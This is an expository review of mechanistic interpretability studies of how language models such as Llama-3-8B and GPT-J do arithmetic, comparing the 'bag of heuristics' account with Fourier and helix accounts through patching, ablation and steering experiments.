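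Another critic accepted that language models use many heuristics but argued that the literal claim is false. The critic cited tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common kind in online text, which suggests a specialised rule. But it also did better when decoding took fewer steps, and it handled shifts of 1 much better than one would expect given how rare they are. The critic took this as a sign that GPT-4 follows a general procedure but sometimes makes mistakes along the way.

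The essay's author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter by one place, plus a limited ability to repeat it, would produce the same results. The critic might call that combination an algorithm, and the author had no objection. But if "heuristic" means a narrow rule, the networks trained on modular addition are already a counterexample to the literal claim.

The first critic suggested making the hypothesis testable by adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers. The author agreed that limits would strengthen the hypothesis but wanted more experiments before committing to a specific one.

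## Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B as a bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, whereas ordinary language models learn arithmetic from whatever calculations occur in their training text. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether these models learn a procedure like column subtraction, memorise a large store of answers, or do something in between. They concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics, which falls between the two.

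The study covered Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, with no worked examples before it. Division ignored the remainder, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. The answer had to fit into one token, which limited it to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two.

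The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, because they wanted to find the components behind right answers. How much of a model's arithmetic this covers depends on how often it is right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
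| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The selection leaves out few prompts for Llama-3-8B but 24 of every 25 subtraction prompts for Pythia-6.9B. The two weaker models look better at division partly because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0.

### From 226 - 68 to 158

To find the components involved, the researchers used activation patching, with prompts such as "21 + 17 =" for the other run. They scored each patch by its effect on the probabilities of the two answers:

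$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(r')}{P_{\text{before}}(r')}+\frac{P_{\text{before}}(r)}{P_{\text{after}}(r)}\right)-1$$

Here *r* is the right answer (158), *r′* is the answer to the other prompt (38), and the subscripts mark probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first ratio is 3 and the second is 1.5, so *E* is 1.25. Most of that score comes from tripling a tiny probability. Such small probabilities could have distorted the ranking, but the researchers found much the same top components when they used logits instead.

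The calculation has three stages. In the first, the MLP in layer 0 adds information about each number to that number's token. For example, one neuron fires for numbers above 100, so it should respond to 226, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, so it should respond to 68. The circuit works with about 1% of this layer's neurons.

Attention heads then carry this information to the equals sign. Three heads do this for all four operators: one in layer 2 carries the operator, one in layer 15 carries the second number, and one in layer 16 carries the first. When the researchers blocked all earlier flow of information into the tokens these heads read, the circuit worked as well as before. Each head therefore carries information about a single token, and the model can do little to combine 226 with 68 before both reach the equals sign, about halfway through its 32 layers. Addition, subtraction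 and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20.

In the last stage, the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Linear probes trained on the residual stream at every layer and position could read the answer only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average activity, the circuit's mean faithfulness was 0.96, with scores for individual operators ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

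Few neurons in these late layers matter much. Nikankin and colleagues patched each neuron separately and ranked them by their effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, roughly 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness. Across 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons per operator.

The researchers report that about 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operator, so they treat the four operators as having separate circuits. The figure seems to come from a measure of overlap, in which the neurons shared by an average pair of operators make up 54% of all the neurons that either one uses. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. At most about 30% of an operator's neurons can then be unique to it, so the four circuits are less separate than the 45% figure suggests.

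### The kinds of rule

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple shapes, such as a diagonal band where the result falls within a certain range, or a grid of evenly spaced lines. They also used the logit lens on each neuron's value vector to find which numbers it favours. From these plots they drew up five types of heuristic:

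| Type | The neuron fires when | Example | Numbers it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies between two limits | Sums from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | a number leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Digit pattern | a number's digits fit a template | Sums with a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464 |
| Equal operands | both numbers are the same | Subtracting a number from itself | 0 |
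| Multi-result | the answer is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

The first three types can apply to either number in the prompt or to the result. For example, the neuron that fires for differences between 150 and 180 is a range heuristic for the result. It is in layer 24 and slightly raises the logit of 158.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a *direct* heuristic, because its activation depends on both numbers and its value vector promotes the matching answers. An *indirect* heuristic depends on only one of the two numbers, and its value vector often seems to contain information for later layers. For example, a neuron in layer 17 fires when one of the numbers has a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. This remainder isn't enough to determine a sum, but a later neuron could combine it with information about the other number.

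Some neurons are surprisingly specific. One in layer 30 responds to multiplications involving multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most, including 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13 too. Other neurons' labels are only approximate. The neuron labelled as detecting differences divisible by 8 most strongly promotes ten numbers that are all divisible by 16.

To label thousands of neurons, the researchers automated the comparison. For each neuron and each proposed rule, the procedure was:

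1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of numbers for one operator.
2. If the rule is direct, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the right answer.
3. Count the prompts that fit the rule, and call this number *k*.
4. Take the *k* prompts with the highest values. If at least 60% of them fit the rule, the neuron gets the label.

With numbers from 0 to 300, 45,451 subtractions have a non-negative answer, and 4,216 of these have an answer from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label for that range if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts have answers in it. A neuron can receive several labels, and the procedure gave at least one to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator.

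### Removing the rules

A label describes only when a neuron is active, so Nikankin and colleagues set neurons to zero in two ways to test whether the model relies on them.

The first test removed every neuron labelled with a particular rule, such as the first number being even, and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. This is a good comparison because the same neurons are missing in both cases. For most of the rules, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit. On those prompts, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

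After a rule was removed, the model therefore still answered correctly on two thirds of the prompts that fit it. One reason is that many neurons do not fire on every prompt their label covers. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might not fire on 226 - 68. Also, each prompt fits many rules, and the remaining ones can still make up a majority.

In the second test, the researchers removed neurons with different labels at once. For each prompt, they used its two numbers and the right answer to find the rules it should fit, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. This was true in all four models, though the effect was stronger in the Llama models than in the other two.

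The labels let someone predict in advance which neurons a given calculation depends on, so this result comes closer to the standard that GPT-2's errors on prompts about keys failed to meet. But the test would probably give a similar result in a network that runs the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because each neuron there also favours some answers over others. Removing the neurons that favour 17, for example, should make the network worse at sums with the answer 17. The ablations therefore show that the neurons are specialised, but not that their rules are unrelated.

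Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, used arithmetic neurons to make Llama-3-8B give chosen answers to addition problems. They selected only the 320 neurons with the largest effects. Zeroing these reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons gave 92.1%.

They then trained a linear classifier to predict one digit of the answer from the 320 activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn answers ending in 6 into answers ending in 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. For the sum 120 + 16, the model should then answer 137 instead of 136. Averaged over all pairs of digits, the method worked 81% of the time for the ones digit and 68% for the tens digit. It worked only 39% of the time for the hundreds digit, even with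 100 neurons.

Du and colleagues made the model give a particular wrong answer, which showed that groups of neurons carry information about particular digits in a form that the rest of the model uses. Ablation can only show that a model needs certain neurons.

### The rules during training

The networks that learned modular addition memorised their training pairs long before they came to rely on the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions saved throughout training. They started with the version from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well by their standard, then examined one every 10,000 steps until the final version at step 143,000.

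More of the final model's heuristic neurons were in place at each successive training checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but the neurons that kept their rules until the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution at a given checkpoint. At every checkpoint, removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer whose rules matched the prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the project's web page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

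The evidence fits that conclusion but covers a limited case. By step 23,000, the model had completed 16% of its training, so an earlier phase of pure memorisation could have ended before then. Pythia-6.9B also never became good at arithmetic, finishing with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so we would not expect to see it change to a reliable algorithm. The experiment did not follow the training of Llama-3-8B, which might have developed differently.

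### Wrong answers

If a model does arithmetic by combining partial rules, its mistakes should depend on which rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B. The first is that the model errs when too few rules fit the prompt. The second is that enough rules fit, but their neurons fire too weakly or contribute too little to the right answer.

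The first version was wrong, because the prompts the model answered incorrectly had more associated heuristic neurons, on average, than those it answered correctly. For the second version, the researchers summed all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly lower on the prompts the model answered incorrectly, and they took this weaker support as the main reason for the failures.

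A slight difference between two averages explains little, and it leaves out the competing answers. The model fails on 226 - 68 when some other number gets more support than 158. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 favours 168 as well as 158, so a prompt with many associated neurons could still produce strong support for a wrong answer. To explain the failures, we would need to compare the support for the right answer with the support for the model's answer, and find which rules account for the difference.

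Du and colleagues have some evidence that more support for the right answer would help. In their sample, Llama-3-8B got the last digit wrong in 388 sums. Strengthening the neurons for the right digit corrected 213 of these errors and left the other 175. The method requires already knowing the right digit, so it can't improve the model's arithmetic by itself.

These results are weaker than the ablation results. A bag of heuristics should make errors that we can trace to particular misleading or missing rules, but the analysis did not trace any errors to such rules. The evidence for the claim so far comes mainly from how the model gets its right answers.

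### What the labels leave open

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, based on patterns that people can recognise. The choice affects how many neurons get a label, because a neuron is more likely to match a rule when the procedure tries more of them. Their remainder rules cover eleven divisors with every possible remainder, which makes 83 rules for each of the two numbers and 83 for the result. They also included ranges of several lengths and templates for up to three digits.

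The 60% threshold is also stricter for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would match the rule for that range on about 9% of its top prompts. But half of all subtractions begin with an even number, so an unrelated neuron would match the rule for even first numbers on about 50%. The researchers set the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand and used the same value for every rule.

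Du and colleagues applied the same 60% test with a much shorter list of only the ten possible digits in each place of the result. It labelled just 66 of their 320 neurons. This is consistent with the 91%, because the short list leaves out ranges, remainders other than last digits, and rules for the numbers in the prompt. However, their classifier could read each digit of the answer from the 320 activations with over 90% accuracy. Many neurons must therefore carry some information about a digit without responding to it strongly enough to pass the test, so a single label can miss much of what a neuron contributes.

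*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also describes circuits for simple arithmetic but groups the neurons differently. It reports that separate sets of MLP neurons produce the hundreds, tens and ones digits of a result, in parallel and independently. This scheme divides the neurons into a few groups, while in the other they look like thousands of assorted ranges, remainders and patterns.

The remaining 9% of neurons had plots without a clear shape. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons may also implement heuristics, with rules that people can't easily recognise. They could equally be part of a more general computation. The two ablation tests removed labelled neurons, so they provide no evidence about what the unlabelled ones do.

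The faithfulness scores are based on a logit ratio that can be high even when a circuit answers wrongly. The zeroing experiments measured accuracy, but they show only that the neurons are necessary. High faithfulness scores, combined with the collapse in accuracy when the neurons were zeroed, are good evidence that the researchers found the right neurons, but they don't show how much of the arithmetic these neurons could do alone.

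The rules about results have a deeper problem. A rule such as "fires when the result is between 150 and 180" describes what a neuron responds to, but not how it gets that information. The result isn't given in the input, so either the neuron computes an approximate difference from the encodings of 226 and 68, or earlier layers have already done so.

Probes that Naganna and colleagues trained on the same model could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19, with a peak of 92.4% in layer 29. The neuron for differences from 150 to 180 is in layer 24, where the residual stream usually already contains a lot of information about the answer. This neuron may therefore be partly turning an existing result into support for particular tokens. If so, its narrowness would reflect how the model writes its answer more than how it subtracts.

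The heuristics still matter, since the model fails without them, but a list of what neurons respond to may be compatible with a general computation underneath. Nikankin and colleagues similarly treat the Fourier features reported in earlier work on addition as one part of a wider mechanism that includes many other features and rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by defining its heuristics from the structure of the task, independently of what any neuron does. It also notes that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

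The finding may also depend on how the model tokenizes numbers. Column subtraction works on separate digits, but Llama-3-8B receives 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with one token per digit might use a different method.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

So far, every prompt has been a bare expression such as "226 - 68 =". If the rules were tied to that notation, the model would need a separate set for word problems. Naganna and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote each calculation as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code, and arranged every prompt so that the answer was a single token at the end.

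Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 2,520 multiplications varied widely with the format. It was 75.4% with symbols, 96.9% with code and 65.3% with word problems, so the model could fail at a multiplication in one format and get it right in another. Separate circuits for each format would explain this, but so would a shared circuit that receives poorer information in some formats.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format and looked for neurons common to all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included less important ones. When they averaged out all the other late-layer neurons, the shared ones preserved most of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect.

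They then used successful calculations to repair failed ones. Suppose the model multiplies 17 by 23 correctly in Python but wrongly in symbols. The researchers ran both prompts, took the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the Python prompt, and inserted them at the last token of the symbolic one. They left everything else as it was. The table gives the results for repairing failures on symbolic prompts, together with a comparison of the heuristic labels:

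| Operator | Failures repaired | Shared neurons | With a label | Same types of rule in all three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 784 | 594 | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | over 97% | 803 | 761 | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% | 733 | 733 | 20.1% |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 768 | 424 | 24.8% |

Activations from the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from differences in how active its neurons are.

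The repairs are less informative about the rules themselves. In the successful run, these neurons are already active in the pattern that produces the right answer, so copying their activations also copies most of the support for that answer. We would expect the repair to work with any mechanism whose last stage is the same in all formats. The experiment does show where the failures come from. The shared neurons can produce the right answer to the symbolic prompt, so the fault must lie in what they receive from earlier layers and attention heads, which Naganna and colleagues did not analyse.

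Comparing the labels tests the rules more directly, and they agree only in part. On average, 30.6% of the neurons compared had exactly the same types of rule, such as "range of the result" or "remainder of the result", in all three formats. Chance would give about 5% for addition and less for the other operators. A score that gives credit for partial matches between sets of types averaged 0.75 out of 1 for pairs of formats. But a neuron can have the same type of rule in two formats and still respond to different ranges or remainders in each. Nearly a quarter of the shared neurons for addition, and almost half for division, had no label to compare.

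The 784 shared neurons for addition are also only about a quarter of the 3,200 that ranked highest in each format. They seem to be the most important quarter, but much of each circuit still varies with the wording.

Other studies support a shared stage of calculation, although they disagree about how far individual components are shared. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models first represent which operation a word problem needs and then carry it out, all within a single pass. When the models failed without writing out any steps, the error was usually in the calculation. The representation of the operation could be moved from one problem to another, which is consistent with differently worded problems sharing a common calculation.

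Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. These circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, so they are coarser than sets of neurons. For expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3", the models used similar circuits whether the prompt had digits or number words, but a different circuit when the task was only to spell out the expression. The circuits thus depended more on the task than on how the numbers were written.

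In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models that accept both text and images five tasks in both forms, including a sum that was either typed or shown in an image. At the position where the model produces its answer, the components used for the two forms overlapped by only 38% on average across the tasks. Yet swapping these components between the text and image circuits hardly reduced faithfulness. Different neurons and heads can therefore perform the same function, so low overlap doesn't prove that a model uses different rules.

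### Are rules shared this widely still narrow?

A rule can apply to many kinds of prompt and still cover few numbers. If a neuron responds to differences between 150 and 180 in symbols, word problems and code, it still responds to only about 9% of the subtractions, and it only narrows the answer to 31 possibilities. It is therefore still a heuristic by the usual definition.

The sharing does rule out a bag with a separate rule for every way of asking a question. Before the late layers, the model must turn "226 apples" and "226 -" into similar information, and that step is general. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama relies on base-10 addition even to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. So the mechanism combines general steps, which prepare the numbers and bring them together, with narrow responses at the end.

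Most of the shared rules also concern the result. On symbolic prompts, nearly 80% of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the shared addition neurons describe the result, and about 20% describe the numbers being added. Rules about the result would work more easily in every format, because the result is the same however the question is worded. The open question about these rules also becomes more important, because the model must combine the two numbers somewhere.

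Whether the late-layer rules amount to an algorithm depends on how regular they are, as it did for the Othello patterns. A rule for sums ending in 7 is narrow, but ten such rules, one for each last digit, follow a single template. Du and colleagues could steer answers towards all ten digits, which suggests that the set of rules is complete, although steering worked better for some digits than for others.

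Neighbouring digits were generally easier to exchange than distant ones. Changing a last digit of 0 to 2 worked 95% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 30% of the time. The digits 9 and 0 also behaved like neighbours, since changing 9 to 0 worked in 99% of cases. This pattern suggests that the model represents the digits as ten points on a circle rather than handling them with ten unrelated rules, which fits the account of addition by rotation that other researchers have proposed for the same kind of model.

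The remaining rules are harder to generate from a short description. The five types are templates, but rebuilding the circuit would still require listing which template each of the 3,200 neurons uses, with which limits or remainders, and how strongly the neuron acts. For modular addition, one formula supplied nearly all of this information. Nikankin and colleagues did not look for such a formula, so although no simple procedure is visible in their list of labels, one could still exist.

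## Addition by rotation in GPT-J and Llama: one mechanism or many rules

Nikankin and colleagues found no single procedure behind the thousands of neurons they labelled. Other researchers, who studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model of the same size, described one in which the model represents each number by its angles on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Small networks do modular addition in much the same way. The two groups describe some of the same kinds of neurons in different terms, but they also disagree about facts.

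### Waves over the number line

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. They used the logit lens to read what each layer contributed to the answer for "Put together 15 and 93". Some components favoured numbers close to 108, and others favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for instance, favoured even numbers.

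A preference that repeats along the number line is a wave. Waves with a period of about 10 or less separate numbers by their remainders, while longer waves separate them by rough size. Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave at a time from the output of every attention layer, every MLP, or both. The table shows the accuracy that was left:

| Where they removed waves | Without long waves | Without short waves |
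|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

The model's number embeddings already contained such waves before the extra training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-2 small, from scratch on sums, it reached only 54% accuracy. With the pretrained number embeddings, kept fixed, it reached 100%. Nikankin and colleagues object that the main experiments used a model with extra training on arithmetic, but Zhou and colleagues also found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without it, when the prompt included four worked examples.

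A wave in a model's embeddings does not prove that the model uses it to add. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger wave at period 10, yet a linear probe read a number's last digit from them no better than chance. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

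A peak at period 10 only requires the ten groups of numbers, one for each last digit, to differ on average. The groups can still overlap if the numbers within each are scattered widely enough. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) reports that different model families encode numbers in almost equivalent wave patterns, and that strengthening these patterns can reduce arithmetic errors. The reduction in errors is better evidence than a peak that models use the patterns, because it comes from changing them.

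### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested models that had no extra training in arithmetic on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The two older models did far better than in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and prompts containing only the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark improved their results greatly by adding an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number."

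They propose that the model's vector for a number *a* has the form

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The bracket contains nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, fitted to the model's activity, determines the direction in which each quantity appears. A point that turns on a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, and here four circles share one line.

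To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, such as 12 + 36. At that number's token, they replaced the model's vector with the helix for 47, then measured how far the logit of 83, the answer to 47 + 36, rose. They compared this with inserting the real vector for 47, and with two other approximations that also used nine quantities. One was a polynomial in *a*. The other came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and assumes nothing about circles. They repeated the test on five other tasks:

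| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* - 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* - *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

On addition and subtraction, the helix works better than PCA and nearly as well as the real vector. It also works for numbers left out of the fit, but it fails when the numbers are shuffled before fitting. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

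The helix does worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and, narrowly, on the equation, so GPT-J's number vectors probably contain something that these tasks use and the helix leaves out.

### How remainders and rough size fix a sum

For 47 + 36, the procedure adds the two angles on each circle and drops full turns:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 36 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
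| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | It leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° | It ends in 3 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 129.6° | 298.8° | It is close to 83 |

An odd number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3, so the candidates are 3, 13, 23 and so on. The largest circle then only has to be accurate to within 5 to distinguish 83 from the other candidates. On its own, it would have to be much more accurate, because neighbouring numbers on it are 3.6° apart.

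Suppose each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of the candidate's angular distance from the answer, as in the Clock algorithm, and the four scores are added with equal weight. The correct answer, 83, then gets 4.00, and its neighbours, 82 and 84, get 1.12. The closest competitors are 73 and 93, with 3.81, because they differ from 83 only on the largest circle. A model that adds this way should therefore often be wrong by exactly 10. GPT-J's errors fit this prediction, since its wrong numbers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

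A person who adds in columns and forgets to carry also gets an answer 10 too low. If GPT-J made this mistake, its answers should be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of that kind. They suspect that GPT-J instead goes wrong when it turns the answer's helix into a choice of token.

The number 183 also gets 4.00, because it has the same position as 83 on all four circles. Only their positions on the line differ, but the line would not be enough by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a very accurate line to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by their positions on it. This gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. Small errors in position can move the result to a neighbouring number, and the small circles correct them.

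### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, and describe four steps:

1. GPT-J represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from attention heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert this helix into support for answer tokens.

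Patching results support the division between steps 3 and 4. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the answer's helix, and they affect the answer mainly through later components. From layer 19, the helix fits less well and the MLPs act more directly on the logits. At some layers, the nine-part helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the last token's activations better than 27 PCA directions did.

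The researchers then selected the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. With every other neuron set to its average, GPT-J still completed 80% of prompts. For each selected neuron they fitted the value $x\cdot k_i$ that it computes before applying its function *f*, using

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left(c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)$$

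With fitted values in place of the neurons' real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its original performance. The fit was generally better for more important neurons.

This template is much looser than the one for modular addition, because it needs 27 fitted numbers for each neuron, while one frequency and one offset described nearly all of what a modular-addition neuron did. The formula shows that most of these neurons' input is a mixture of waves and straight lines, but a model could combine such mixtures in more than one way.

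Step 3, in which the model adds, is the least certain part. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses the same cosine and sine identities as the Clock, but they could not isolate that calculation. They note that GPT-J might instead use something like the numerical integration found in Pizza networks.

The answer's helix also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, although Llama adds most accurately. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons published by Nikankin and colleagues look different from GPT-J's. They suggest that Llama's MLPs, which have a multiplying gate, support other methods. In a post with the paper's title, Kantamneni says language models probably use "multiple algorithms coupled together".

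### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, examines in Llama-3.1-8B the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. It compares plain addition with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

Llama answered every question about adding months correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it had to continue past December. This suggests that it doesn't add six months by moving six places around a circle, even though it represents the months as points on one. If it did, going from December to January would be the same as any other step.

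The researchers used *distributed alignment search* to look for the calculation. This method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. For example, one prompt might be "two months after April" and another "six months after October". If the method has found the directions for the starting month, copying the activity along them from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October.

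Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting point or the number of steps independently on all three calendar tasks, with 93% to 99% success on new pairs of prompts. After that MLP, success in swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could now swap the result. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The pattern was less clear for plain addition, where swaps of a single input succeeded only 62% to 64% of the time. Llama may already have partly combined the two numbers before this MLP.

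The researchers next copied the result from one task into another. When they inserted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. These transfers worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. On months, they worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly.

The reverse transfer inserted the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt. In over 60% of such transfers, Llama gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 in this example). It never named a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the transfer. Layer 18 had therefore calculated an ordinary sum, which later layers converted into a month. Even for questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transfer produced the correct sum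 63% of the time.

We would expect the extra 100 from the circles, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds when it counts months, since those sums are always small.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

The researchers then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that add to the directions carrying the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of that MLP. Nearly all the neurons that met the same standard on the calendar tasks were among them. The table shows accuracy after two ablations that left every other layer intact:

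| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | Only these 28 kept in the layer's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, 1 to 12 steps | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 steps | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 steps | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the period-10 cluster, for example, a neuron's activation repeats each time the sum rises by 10, and the neuron writes to the directions that encode the sum's position on the period-10 circle. The two neurons for period 2 push in opposite directions for odd and even sums. When the researchers removed only those two, Llama shifted some probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, as we would expect if the circles with short periods refine a rough estimate.

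Many of these neurons also show how Llama could multiply cosines and sines. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two values and multiplies them. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, one value responds when the starting hour is divisible by 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. Both respond to six hours after 15:00, which is evidence that the sum, 21, also leaves remainder 1.

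Taken alone, this looks like a narrow rule about particular hours, but the cluster has only six neurons, too few to have one rule for each of the 25 pairs of remainders from division by 5. Each neuron adds an arrow to the period-5 circle, with a length that depends on its activation, and the six arrows together point roughly to the correct remainder. This is good evidence for a shared calculation. The evidence that Llama multiplies one number's wave by the other's is weaker on plain addition, where none of the 28 neurons separates its inputs in this way.

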